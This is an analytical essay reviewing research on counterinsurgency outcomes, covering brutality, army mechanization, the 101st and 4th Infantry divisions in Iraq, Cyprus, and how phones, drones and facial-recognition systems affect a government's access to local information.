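Sri Lanka and Nagorno-Karabakh also fit the pattern. By 2006 the Tamil Tigers were defending territory with something close to a regular army, and the larger Sri Lankan army destroyed them in just under three years. The Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh defended fixed positions in 2023 and gave up after a day.

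Ukraine is the big exception. Russia attacked directly in 2022 and Ukraine defended itself mainly with its regular army, so Russia should have won quickly, but it didn't. Western weapons and money helped Ukraine a great deal, but most arrived after the attack on Kyiv had failed. As in Korea and the Arab-Israeli wars, a supposedly weak side did well in open battle.

### Whether brutality works

One of the thesis's four predictions is that a strong side willing to harm civilians will defeat guerrillas. In 2001 Arreguín-Toft wrote that barbarism appeared to work against guerrillas, but only militarily. It backfires on a government that wants lasting political control. France broke the FLN's network in Algiers in 1957 and lost Algeria five years later. He described this as giving up victory in peace for victory in war, and called it "a poor policy at best".

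By 2005 he was more doubtful. The book says that barbarism rarely works even militarily and almost always does political damage. To have any chance of working, it has to be thorough and carried out by special units. Even Nazi Germany could not manage this in the countries it occupied. Survivors escaped and told others what was happening, and resistance grew.

Brutality can also harm the army that uses it. Johannes Blaskowitz, a German commander in occupied Poland, complained to his superiors that the mass murder of Jews and Poles was spreading brutality and moral decay among German troops "like an epidemic". Brutality also gives enemy soldiers a strong reason to keep fighting if they expect to be murdered when they surrender.

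Arreguín-Toft thinks the effect of brutality changed. Before the First World War, murder and torture could frighten people into submission. After the Second, they more often provoked resistance, which he attributes to nationalism. If he is right, this would help explain why strong sides began to lose same-approach wars. But it would also mean that the pairing of strategies doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because the same pairing favored the strong side in one century but not the next.

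His published data can't confirm this because, as Souva notes, they show only whether the approaches matched. Readers can't tell how often barbarism succeeded or guerrilla warfare failed. A same-approach victory might be a regular army beating another regular army in a month, or an occupier starving out a rebellion over ten years.

Studies of single wars have found conflicting results. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Jason Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. Much of the shelling followed no military pattern, so it is more likely to have caused the difference.

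Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They tracked which side controlled each South Vietnamese hamlet over time and found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

Both results can be true, since a village can produce fewer attacks without becoming loyal to the government. The circumstances also differed. A Vietnamese villager whose home had been bombed could often turn to the Viet Cong for protection, while Chechen rebels had much less to offer by 2005.

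*The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) adds harm to civilians to the Lanchester equations, a standard set of formulas for how two forces wear each other down. In some versions of the model, more harm to civilians can weaken the insurgents over one range of harm and strengthen them over another. The paper cites Guatemala and El Salvador as places where extreme brutality cut insurgents off from the population and their supplies. A government can't use the model to determine in advance which range it is in. Guatemala's army kept the rebels from taking power, but a UN-backed truth commission later estimated that more than 200,000 people were killed or forcibly disappeared in the war, and attributed 93 percent of the documented violations to the state.

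## Mechanized armies and the loss of local information

Punishing civilians can weaken guerrillas or strengthen them, depending partly on whether an army punishes the right people. Lyall and Wilson argue that governments became worse at this in the twentieth century because their armies came to rely on vehicles. Changes in strategy account for only a modest part of the rise in weak-side victories. A change in the armies might explain why methods that worked in 1850 no longer did in 1950.

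### How armies learned who the rebels were

Guerrillas usually look and live like the civilians around them, so a government has trouble telling the two apart. Political scientists call this the identification problem. Neighbors often know who the guerrillas are, and the government needs some of those neighbors to share what they know.

Before the First World War, an army on campaign got most of its food, water and fodder from local people. It bought supplies, demanded them or stole them. Lyall and Wilson call this a foraging army and think that its constant search for supplies helped it against guerrillas:

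1. Soldiers had to deal with villagers all the time, because otherwise they and their horses would go hungry.
2. Through these dealings they learned the local languages, who held power and which groups disliked each other.
3. This knowledge helped them recruit collaborators and work out which villagers were helping the rebels.
4. They could then reward their supporters and punish their enemies, which gave everyone else a reason to cooperate.

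Lyall and Wilson call this kind of punishment selective, meaning that it fell on chosen targets. Foraging armies were still often brutal, but a villager who stayed out of the rebellion had a better chance of being spared.

These armies also consisted mostly of infantry, while a mechanized army has fewer soldiers free to meet local people. An American M1A2 tank needs a crew of four, and a Bradley armored vehicle needs two to four. When the other soldiers get out to patrol, some have to stay to guard the vehicles. Others repair the vehicles or bring fuel and spare parts. Villages can't provide the fuel and parts, so they come from home along supply lines that more soldiers have to protect. To keep all this manageable, mechanized armies tend to live on a few large, isolated bases.

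Vehicles let a unit cover more ground, but it may then pass through many places without staying in any of them. This can make residents less willing to inform, because guerrillas may kill informers, and soldiers who have driven back to a fortified base are not there to protect them.

Lyall and Wilson call the result information starvation. An army that doesn't know who the rebels are can either leave them alone or use force against whole groups of people. If it punishes the innocent as often as the guilty, staying out of the rebellion no longer keeps anyone safe, and some people will turn to the rebels for protection. Rebels sometimes attack soldiers in neutral areas to provoke such reprisals. Because few people tell the army anything, it is also slow to learn that its methods are failing.

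The claim that foraging produced useful information is the least certain part of this argument. Soldiers who took farmers' grain met the farmers, but the farmers had good reason to lie to them. Lyall and Wilson measure only what kind of army each government had, and they rely on historians' accounts for how much foraging armies learned.

### Why armies kept their vehicles

If vehicles made armies worse at fighting guerrillas, governments threatened by guerrillas might have bought fewer of them. Instead they bought more.

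One possible reason is military culture. Officers who earn promotion by preparing for tank battles tend to treat guerrilla war as secondary, a common criticism of the US Army in Vietnam. Lyall and Wilson doubt that this was the root cause, because armies in very different countries mechanized in similar ways. In their data, a country's level of mechanization is almost uncorrelated with how democratic it is or with its material power.

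Governments may also have mechanized because they feared their neighbors' tanks. A government can sensibly accept being worse at fighting guerrillas if it thinks defeat by a neighbor would be a greater disaster. Lyall and Wilson object that mechanization sped up after 1945, just when states had become much less likely to disappear through conquest. This objection is weak because Israel, Egypt, India and Pakistan all had good reason to expect tank battles, and some states may have survived partly because they were well armed.

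Lyall and Wilson attribute the spread of mechanized armies to both industry and prestige. The industrial powers won two world wars by applying mass production to war, and by then they had invested too much in mechanized armies to give them up easily. Poorer countries copied them because tanks had become a mark of a modern state, and the superpowers modeled their allies' armies on their own. This helps explain why Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen, which had little industry and faced threats from inside their own borders, became at least as mechanized as Russia, Britain, Germany and the United States.

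### Soldiers per vehicle

To measure mechanization, Lyall and Wilson divide the number of people in a country's armed forces by its number of armored vehicles. They count tanks, armored personnel carriers, other armored fighting vehicles, scout cars and self-propelled artillery, but not trucks. The figures come from the year before each war, so the war itself can't have changed them. They sort the armies into four levels, with about a quarter of the cases in each:

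| Level | Soldiers per armored vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (least mechanized) | 834 or more |
| 2 | 288 to 833 |
| 3 | 109 to 287 |
| 4 (most mechanized) | 11 to 108 |

These figures cover 167 insurgencies, all after 1917. A separate measure records whether the government used more than 25 helicopters. The comparison across the whole period from 1800 to 2005 records only whether a war came before or after armies mechanized. It uses November 1917 as the dividing line, when British forces attacked the German lines at Cambrai with tanks, aircraft and artillery together.

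They then use a regression to estimate how each measure affects the chance of a government victory when other factors stay the same, such as the distance from the capital and whether the rebels had outside support. The results are:

| Change | Estimated fall in the government's chance of winning | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the foraging era to the machine era | 89% | 33% to 155% |
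| Using railways for supply, before 1918 | 18% | A rise of 2% to a fall of 45% |
| From mechanization level 1 to level 4, 1918–2005 | 50% | 7% to 89% |
| From level 1 to level 4, 1945–2005 | 61% | 3% to 116% |
| Using more than 25 helicopters, 1945–2005 | 58% | 22% to 92% |

These are relative falls. If an army at level 1 had a 40 percent chance of winning, a fall of 50 percent would leave a similar army at level 4 with a 20 percent chance. The interval is very wide, so the true effect could be small or very large.

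More mechanized armies did worse than less mechanized armies fighting in the same decade. This is the best evidence for the thesis, because it means the link is not just a result of mechanization and defeat both becoming more common over time. The result also held when Lyall and Wilson adjusted for region, newly independent states, and countries with unusually good or bad records. But the level of mechanization alone barely helps predict who won. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a model improves prediction, is only 0.02, where zero means no improvement.

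The raw helicopter figures are more striking. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars (12.5 percent), while those that did not won 41 of 103 (40 percent). But this measure counts helicopters used during the war, and governments may send them to the wars they find hardest, so their use could be a sign of a difficult war rather than a cause of defeat.

The railway result is weaker. European armies began to supply distant campaigns by rail in the 1870s, which reduced their need to forage. Governments used railways in 22 of the 119 wars of the foraging era. On a scale where a win scores 2 and a loss 0, these governments averaged 1.41, compared with 1.68 for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100. The wars with railways also came later and were perhaps bigger, so the gap may have other causes.

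### Impossible percentages and the role of power

Two of the published intervals include falls in probability of more than 100 percent, which are impossible because a probability cannot go below zero.

The 89 percent estimate for the change of era is also too high. In the full regression, the machine era multiplies the odds of a government victory by about 0.17, which cannot lower any probability by more than 83 percent. Lyall and Wilson must have calculated their percentages in some other way, or made a mistake. The regression itself gives a more believable result, in which a government's chance of winning would fall from 80 percent in the foraging era to about 40 percent in the machine era, close to what happened. The 50 percent fall between levels 1 and 4 is consistent with the regression behind it.

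Lyall and Wilson also tested whether a country's score on the Correlates of War index of material power predicts victory over insurgents. Higher scores did predict victory in the foraging era, but after 1917 the estimated effect was less than a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that mechanized warfare cut the link between power and victory.

This finding would be very important for explaining why weak sides win, but it isn't secure. The foraging-era estimate comes from 112 wars fought by only 20 governments, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. In the regression that includes helicopters, more powerful governments did significantly better after 1945 as well. Material power may have continued to help governments while something else hurt them.

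### What the vehicle data leave unexplained

No army had tanks before the First World War, so the data on vehicles can't show why governments did better in 1880 than in 1960. That comparison depends on the before-and-after variable, which reflects not only mechanization but everything else that changed after 1917, including mass literacy, radio, nationalism and the declining legitimacy of colonial rule. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that it is a crude measure. Their comparisons within decades solve this problem only for differences among modern armies.

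Their results for 1918–2005 allow a rough estimate of how much mechanization could explain. Governments won about 35 percent of their wars against insurgents in this period, compared with about 80 percent before it. If the chance of winning falls by half from level 1 to level 4, in equal steps, armies at level 1 must have won about 47 percent of their wars to produce an average of 35. Had every modern army been at level 1, the success rate would have been about 12 points higher, which is roughly a quarter of the 45-point gap between the two eras. Even with a fall of 89 percent, the largest that the interval allows, armies at level 1 would have won about 63 percent, still well below the earlier 80 percent.

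The helicopter figures support the same conclusion. Governments that used few or no helicopters still failed to win in 60 percent of their wars after 1945.

Lyall and Wilson could reply that even the least mechanized modern armies had stopped foraging and started moving by truck, so they had already lost much of their contact with local people. That may be true, but a count of armored vehicles can't confirm it.

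Mechanized armies spread widely only during the Cold War. If governments began losing mainly after 1945, as Arreguín-Toft's list suggests, the timing fits the spread of vehicles and the breakup of the European empires equally well. If they began losing soon after 1918, most armies still had too few armored vehicles for mechanization to have caused the losses.

### Two American divisions in Iraq

To test whether vehicles cut armies off from information, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. Both belonged to the same army and fought in the same war, so government, national power and war aims can't explain any difference in their results. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanized unit in the US Army. The 101st Airborne Division had few vehicles, and most of those were unarmored Humvees.

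| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Length of tour | 12 months | 10 months |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169 (whole task force), mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Attacks per day | About 5 | More than any other American division |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry Division covers a task force of 35,000 that included the division. That task force had 75 percent more soldiers than the 101st but sent out fewer patrols.

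The 101st gathered information mainly through foot patrols. Between 40 and 90 of its daily patrols included Iraqi forces, who knew the language and the area. Its soldiers also handed out the number of an anonymous tip line. Tips from local people rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January 2004. By the autumn, the division was regularly raiding particular houses for weapons or for people whom informants had named.

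The 4th Infantry Division drove armored vehicles through towns as a show of force. One officer told Lyall and Wilson that the vehicles had "shock effect value", while others thought they mainly caused resentment. When a convoy passed, Iraqis had to pull over, and its soldiers pointed weapons at them. The division arrested nearly 10,000 people during its tour. The Army's inspector general concluded that the division was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The division also took relatives of suspected insurgents hostage.

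Attacks on the 101st declined over time, while attacks on the 4th Infantry Division rose sharply after the summer of 2003. Its commander, Raymond Odierno, said his division had faced three times as many attacks as the rest of Iraq combined.

More soldiers of the 101st died, even though it faced far fewer attacks. Lyall and Wilson see this as a tradeoff, since soldiers who walk among the population learn more but are easier to kill. They are probably right in general, but the figures make the tradeoff look larger than it is. Seventeen of the 101st's deaths were unrelated to foot patrols and happened when two of its helicopters collided over Mosul in November 2003.

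The helicopters also complicate the comparison. The 101st, supposedly the less mechanized division, had 161, while the 4th Infantry Division had 96, and Lyall and Wilson link helicopters to defeat elsewhere in their article. Both divisions would also fall at or beyond the most mechanized end of the article's four-level scale, although the 101st's figure includes unarmored Humvees, which the scale excludes.

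### Differences between the two areas

The 101st had the harder job in some ways. Its area was larger and more mountainous, and it contained 6.4 million people, compared with 3.4 million in the 4th Infantry Division's area. Lyall and Wilson note that the two areas were similarly mixed in ethnicity and language, but similar diversity does not mean people felt the same way about the Americans. Many people in the 101st's area were Kurds, whose fighters had helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Tikrit, near Saddam's birthplace and home to many of his generals. The division would probably have met more resistance than the 101st even if all its soldiers had gone on foot.

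The city of Sharqat provides a better comparison because each division was responsible for one side of the river that runs through it. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry Division occasionally drove through the western half. As crime and attacks grew in the west, the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole city. The occupation authorities refused because they did not want to set a precedent. This is the best evidence in the case study, but it covers only one city, and Lyall and Wilson's account comes from an interview with an American major.

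The two commanders also differed. David Petraeus, who led the 101st, set up employment programs and formal links with tribal leaders, but his division's shortage of tanks did not require him to do so. The evidence is uneven because many of the internal records came from the 101st, where Wilson had been chief of plans. Lyall and Wilson surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and they describe the comparison as suggestive, not definitive.

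The 101st left in early 2004, and a force less than half its size took over its area. That November, insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the area's largest city, and most of the police deserted.

Supporters of the thesis can point out that security collapsed after most of the foot soldiers left. Critics can reply that the 101st had not built anything that could survive its departure. Officers interviewed by Lyall and Wilson had already noticed that Iraqis gave them less information near the end of a tour, because the Iraqis did not yet trust the next unit to protect them. The 101st's methods seem to have secured cooperation for as long as enough soldiers stayed, which is an achievement but much less than winning the war.

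### Other sources of information

General Stanley McChrystal's command in Afghanistan cited the article as a source of guidance. Several academic critics, however, argued that politics had changed more than armies had.

MacDonald thinks colonial governments lost political advantages as colonial rule became less profitable and less legitimate. These advantages included local collaborators, weak opposition from other powers and the freedom to choose which battles to fight. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, he found that colonial insurgencies after 1918 were significantly more likely to end in defeat for the government.

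If he is right about collaborators, armies may never have needed foraging to learn about a population. A chief who had sided with the empire could tell its officers who the rebels were, and probably knew far more than a foraging soldier could learn. When such people stopped cooperating, more foot soldiers would not have replaced them. But MacDonald's finding has the same weakness as Lyall and Wilson's comparison of eras. Colonial governments and armored armies both did badly after 1918, so we can't tell from the date alone which change was to blame.

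In *It's All the Rage* (2010), Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto also rejected the thesis and blamed politics, especially the spread of the idea that peoples have a right to govern themselves. In their view, this idea gave rebels legitimacy abroad, made local elites reluctant to work with foreign rulers and limited how much force governments could use.

Lyall and Wilson accept part of this. They find that foreign occupiers did worse than other governments after 1917, and that outside support helped insurgents in both eras. They also adjust for these factors and find that more mechanized armies still did worse. This reasonably supports the claim that mechanization hurts armies, but not the claim that it is the main reason governments began to lose.

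### Foot soldiers in Cyprus

*Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (Scarinzi, 2021) argues that the British campaign in Cyprus from 1955 to 1959 should have been an easy case for the thesis. Britain fought EOKA, the Greek Cypriot movement for union with Greece, almost entirely with infantry and police. By December 1956 it had nearly 31,000 soldiers on the island, with no tanks and at most 60 scout cars. In the mountains, the cavalry sometimes used horses or mules instead of the cars. EOKA had about 300 trained fighters and some 750 helpers in the villages.

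Scarinzi divides the thesis into three steps and finds that the case fits none of them well:

- **Contact should produce information.** Greek Cypriots told the British very little. Many supported union with Greece, and EOKA killed people it suspected of informing. The British learned most from captured documents, including the 250,000-word diary of EOKA's leader, Georgios Grivas, and from prisoners who faced the death penalty for possessing weapons.
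- **Information should make force more selective.** The British avoided mass reprisals both before and after they had good intelligence. They worried about journalists on the island and about complaints from Greece at the United Nations.
- **Selective force should produce victory.** The British badly damaged EOKA but did not destroy it. The war ended mainly because Greece feared that Turkey would divide the island, and so accepted independence for Cyprus instead of union.

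One case can't refute a claim about averages, and Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that lightly equipped armies sometimes lose. But the first step is central to their argument, and it failed in Cyprus, where Britain had one soldier or police officer for every Greek Cypriot household. Soldiers who live near civilians give them a chance to talk, but the civilians must also want to, or fear the government more than the rebels.

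Cyprus also shows a problem with the data. Lyall and Wilson's dataset places Britain at the second-highest level of mechanization for this war because it counts the whole British military, including armored units stationed elsewhere. The force in Cyprus had about one armored vehicle for every 500 people, which would put it at the second-lowest level. If the dataset scores Cyprus as a draw or a loss, as its rules suggest it should, the war counts as evidence against mechanized armies even though the soldiers there fought mostly on foot.

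Such errors could bias the results in either direction. If they are random, they probably make the effect of vehicles look smaller than it is. But rich countries with large tank forces often sent light troops to distant colonies, and if many of those wars ended in withdrawal, vehicles would appear to have caused defeats in which they played little part.

### Whether vehicles lead to more civilian deaths

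Armies that can't identify rebels can be expected to kill more civilians. In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) tracked armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 to test whether either side deliberately killed more civilians as the government's army acquired more armored vehicles per soldier.

He found that mechanization had no clear effect on killings by government forces. A very high level of mechanization was associated with about 80 fewer civilian deaths than no mechanization, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be an increase. Mechanization also had no detectable effect on how many civilians died in combat or on the ratio of civilians to rebels killed.

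Rebels, however, killed more civilians as governments mechanized. Mehrl estimates 190 or 590 additional deaths for the same increase in mechanization, depending on which other factors he includes. He suggests that armored vehicles help governments on the battlefield, so civilians move towards the side that looks likely to win, and rebels use violence to stop them. Lyall and Wilson instead expect civilians to turn to the rebels for protection.

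These results are evidence against the idea that vehicles generally make governments more murderous, but they test only part of the thesis because they count only deaths. The main complaints about the 4th Infantry Division in Iraq were instead about mass arrests, hostage-taking and guns pointed at drivers.

Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser give the thesis some support in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017), which Mehrl cites for its finding that governments with mechanized armies fight longer civil wars. They argue that such armies must choose between indiscriminate violence, which loses them public support, and letting rebels operate fairly freely. Longer wars don't necessarily end in defeat, though, since strong sides won most of their long wars before 1900.

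Ryan Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, and Jacob Walden tracked American and British battalions in Iraq by district and month from 2004 to 2008. Ground troops caused 62 percent of the incidents in which the American-led coalition harmed civilians. Van Wie reports in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot.

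He attributes this to the time armor gives soldiers to think. A crew that comes under fire can look for the attacker, check with its commander and use a stabilized, more accurate gun. Soldiers on foot have to fire back immediately to protect themselves, and may call in artillery or aircraft. Lyall and Wilson think soldiers win trust by sharing the population's risks, but this evidence suggests frightened and exposed soldiers can also be more dangerous to the people around them.

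### Tanks in Ramadi

Van Wie and Walden also argue that how a unit uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has. Their main example is an American armored brigade that arrived in Ramadi, west of Baghdad, in 2006. It was equipped much like the 4th Infantry Division, with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. Insurgents controlled most of the city and launched nearly 100 attacks a day.

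The brigade used its armor to drive insurgents out of neighborhoods and fight off their counterattacks. As it gained control, it set up 12 outposts around the city and sent more soldiers out on foot. Residents began to provide information, and violence fell steadily over the nine months of its tour. Van Wie concludes that armor is most useful for clearing well-armed insurgents from an area, while foot patrols become more important afterwards, when the remaining insurgents hide among civilians.

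The brigade's methods may not fully explain its success. During the same months, many of the Sunni tribes around Ramadi turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and sent men to join the police. The Americans encouraged and protected them, but the tribes had their own reasons, including al-Qaeda's murders of tribal leaders. A brigade using the same methods in 2004 might have received far fewer tips.

Ramadi is still a serious problem for the idea that vehicles keep an army from changing bad habits. The mechanized 1st Armored Division had used methods similar to those in Ramadi when it was in Baghdad in 2003–04, while the 82nd Airborne Division, a light unit, failed to adapt to the insurgency. Lyall and Wilson allow for exceptions. They recommend more infantry, better language training and smaller bases closer to the population. The brigade in Ramadi set up such bases and kept its tanks.

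## Whether phones, drones and surveillance restore the lost information

The brigade in Ramadi made progress once residents began giving it information. Lyall and Wilson thought every army would depend on such help, because there were "no technological shortcuts" to what soldiers learn from daily contact. A captain they interviewed said that by the end of their tour his men knew where snipers hid, as well as who owned the shops, who the imams were, which ethnic groups lived on which streets and whether the water worked.

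Governments now have far better sensors and software than the 101st Airborne had in 2003. Whether these make up for missing contact depends on what an army needs to find out:

- where a person is
- who that person is, and whom they work with
- what the neighbors will tolerate, and what they will report

Phones, cameras and aircraft locate people very well. They can also show who talks to whom, but someone still has to work out which of a suspect's contacts are rebels and which are relatives. Neighbors can send tips by phone if they are willing to inform.

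### Phones and tips in Iraq

At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraq's population had mobile coverage. Insurgents wanted more coverage because it helped them coordinate attacks, and in 2005 they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. One could reasonably have expected violence to rise as the network grew.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that new mobile phone towers in Iraq were followed by fewer insurgent attacks. They matched the opening dates of 2,416 towers with 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces in 63 districts between 2004 and early 2009. In their strictest model, which adjusts for changing conditions in each province, 1.8 extra towers in a district predicted 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, about 10 percent of the average. The effect faded after about two months, and chance could produce such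 a result nearly one time in ten.

The second test is more convincing. It compares towers that brought phones to new places with towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. It covers 1,859 towers and the 120 days before and after each one opened. If companies had built where fighting was about to die down, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower. They fell only around the towers that extended coverage, by about 40 percent of the average. The estimate is no longer statistically significant if only towers with at least 90 percent new coverage count as new, but the comparison group then includes many towers that also reached new places. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is very little by the standards of that war.

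Iraq's mobile phone network could have helped the Coalition in two ways. American forces tracked phones, which helped them find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. Civilians could also call in tips from home, which was safer than being seen talking to a soldier.

A tracked commander may be caught far from the tower used to locate him, so tracking should reduce violence across a district but not especially near the new tower. Tips should reduce it in both places. The local fall in attacks therefore suggests that tips caused most of the reduction. So does the larger fall in Sunni districts, where insurgents were best able to punish informers. Around towers that mostly extended coverage to new areas, roadside bombs became rarer while mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from elsewhere, became more common. Shapiro and Weidmann draw these inferences cautiously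 because the records of tips are secret.

If they are right, phones worked by making it less dangerous to inform. That supports Lyall and Wilson's view that the information comes from neighbors, but not their view that soldiers have to be on the street to get it.

Acting on tips and keeping the network running also require a capable force. In Afghanistan, the Taliban made companies switch off phone towers at night and destroyed some towers so that villagers could not call in reports. Shapiro and Weidmann also discuss a study of Africa that found a slightly higher chance of recorded violence after coverage arrived. Part of that increase may be better reporting, since people with phones can tell journalists about attacks. Many governments there could also do little with the information.

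### Drones over Pakistan

A drone can watch a village for hours, but its operators need to know whom to look for. The political scientist Asfandyar Mir studied how the United States solved this problem in Waziristan, on Pakistan's border with Afghanistan, where it attacked al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban from 2004 to 2014.

Mir's *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) divides the campaign into two periods. Until 2007, the United States lacked detailed knowledge of the local population and could not act quickly on what it did know. During this period, both groups recruited, built bases and made alliances. From 2008, the United States had a large drone fleet, intercepted communications on a large scale and could strike quickly. Both groups then lost bases and fighters and began to quarrel internally.

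In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Dylan Moore estimated the program's effect on violence. In the year before the program, the area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The strikes did not kill enough people to account for the drop. Militants who expected to be targeted next stopped moving and communicating freely, and they suspected one another of spying.

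Pakistan's army was also fighting in the region during these years, so it may deserve some of the credit. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, used data for 2007–11 and also found some evidence that strikes disrupt militant groups, but no sign of long-term effects.

The drone campaign in Pakistan relied on local partners as well as sensors. Mir explains in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that Pakistani intelligence secretly helped the CIA find its targets, and that such a campaign needs local partners' data on the population. In Yemen, the United States lacked steady surveillance until 2013 and had no capable partner, and it struggled to identify anyone.

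In 2016 the Obama administration estimated that 473 strikes outside active war zones from 2009 to 2015, in Pakistan and several other countries, had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization, put the number at 380 to 801. Mir accepts that the strikes harmed civilians but found no tangible rise in local recruitment as a result. Surviving militants told him about desertions and about new recruits nobody trusted because they might be spies.

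Mir also warned that someone has to govern the area after the strikes. Pakistan's army could send in troops to consolidate the gains, but the Afghan government was too weak to do so even if strikes badly damaged the Taliban. He was right about Afghanistan, where years of American air power did not prevent the Taliban's return in 2021. The gains in Pakistan did not last either. The Pakistani Taliban had a safer refuge once their allies ruled Afghanistan, and the Global Terrorism Index attributed 558 deaths to them in 2024, 90 percent more than the year before.

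### Software that identifies people

Software now recognizes known faces well. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, produced 10 false alerts and helped officers make 962 arrests. Critics pointed out that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The consequences also depend on what officers do with a match. In January 2025 the Washington Post found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a facial recognition match, often without basic checks such as asking for an alibi.

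The London system compares passers-by with an existing police list of wanted people. Deciding who belongs on such a list is much harder. In a war against insurgents, the software has to infer membership of an armed group from circumstantial signs, such as a person's contacts.

The best-known attempt to restore the lost information is Israel's in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample and found about 10 percent of the entries wrong. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior fighter. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking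 intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

If the 10 percent applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The 10 percent cannot be compared directly with London's ten errors in three million, because most people who walk past a camera are not on any list. More importantly, the police can check a face against the person in front of them, while nobody can easily check whether a dead man belonged to Hamas, so the true error rate in Gaza may never be known.

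Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead by the ceasefire of October 2025. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. By those counts, fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead, though the true share would be higher if Israel had also killed fighters it could not name. The army rejected the figures, and Israeli officials have said Israel killed around 20,000 militants. These numbers do not isolate the effect of the software, because the death toll also depends on the choice of weapons and how many civilian deaths a commander will accept.

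Israel killed most of Hamas's senior leaders. (The soldiers who killed its head, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024 came across him without knowing who he was.) But within days of the ceasefire, armed Hamas men were back on the streets in the part of Gaza that Israeli troops had left, killing members of rival clans. Two years of finding and killing individuals had not produced anyone else who could govern there.

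### Cheap technology on the weaker side

The same inventions also help the people an army is looking for. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* describes two competing effects of phones, which help rebels organize but also help civilians inform on them. The Taliban experienced both effects. They had attacked phone towers, but in 2021 they used phone calls and WhatsApp to negotiate the surrender of government troops.

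Encryption protects the content of a message, but a phone still reveals other things about its owner, such as their location. Avoiding phones can be dangerous too. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had given its members pagers partly because Israel could track their phones. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of the pagers. That attack, and another on the group's radios the next day, killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands.

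Drones have changed the balance more. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. Even the lower figure is a lot of damage for such cheap weapons. In Colombia, a drone attack on a police operation in August 2025 brought down a helicopter and killed 13 officers. The president blamed a faction of the FARC that had rejected the 2016 peace agreement.

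Weaker forces can also attack the sensors. In the spring of 2025 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, shot down seven American Reaper drones in about six weeks. The drones had cost more than $200 million in total. The American bombing campaign ended that May in a truce that left the Houthis in power in the capital.

The advantage rebels gain from drones can be short-lived. Rebels in Myanmar used cheap drones to help overrun army posts in 2023. By 2025 the army had large numbers of Chinese drones and jamming equipment, and was retaking towns.

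Both sides can also use commercial AI. The American company Clearview AI gave Ukraine its facial recognition service in 2022, and by late 2023 Ukrainian officials had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. The AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations, work that would once have needed a skilled team. Three months later it reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. Neither Claude case was part of a war, and there is still little evidence about how much insurgents gain from such tools.

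### Control of a whole population

The best evidence that digital tools can help control a population, rather than find particular people in it, comes from China. But the Chinese government is not fighting an insurgency, so the evidence is about keeping control rather than winning it.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) compares Chinese counties that got the national police surveillance system, Golden Shield, at different times. The system's first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing, it alerted the local police so they could stop the journey. Counties that had this by 2005 went on to spend between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than comparable counties. The second phase added street cameras, and counties that piloted them had about one more political prisoner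 per ten counties each year, a large increase on an average of 1.3.

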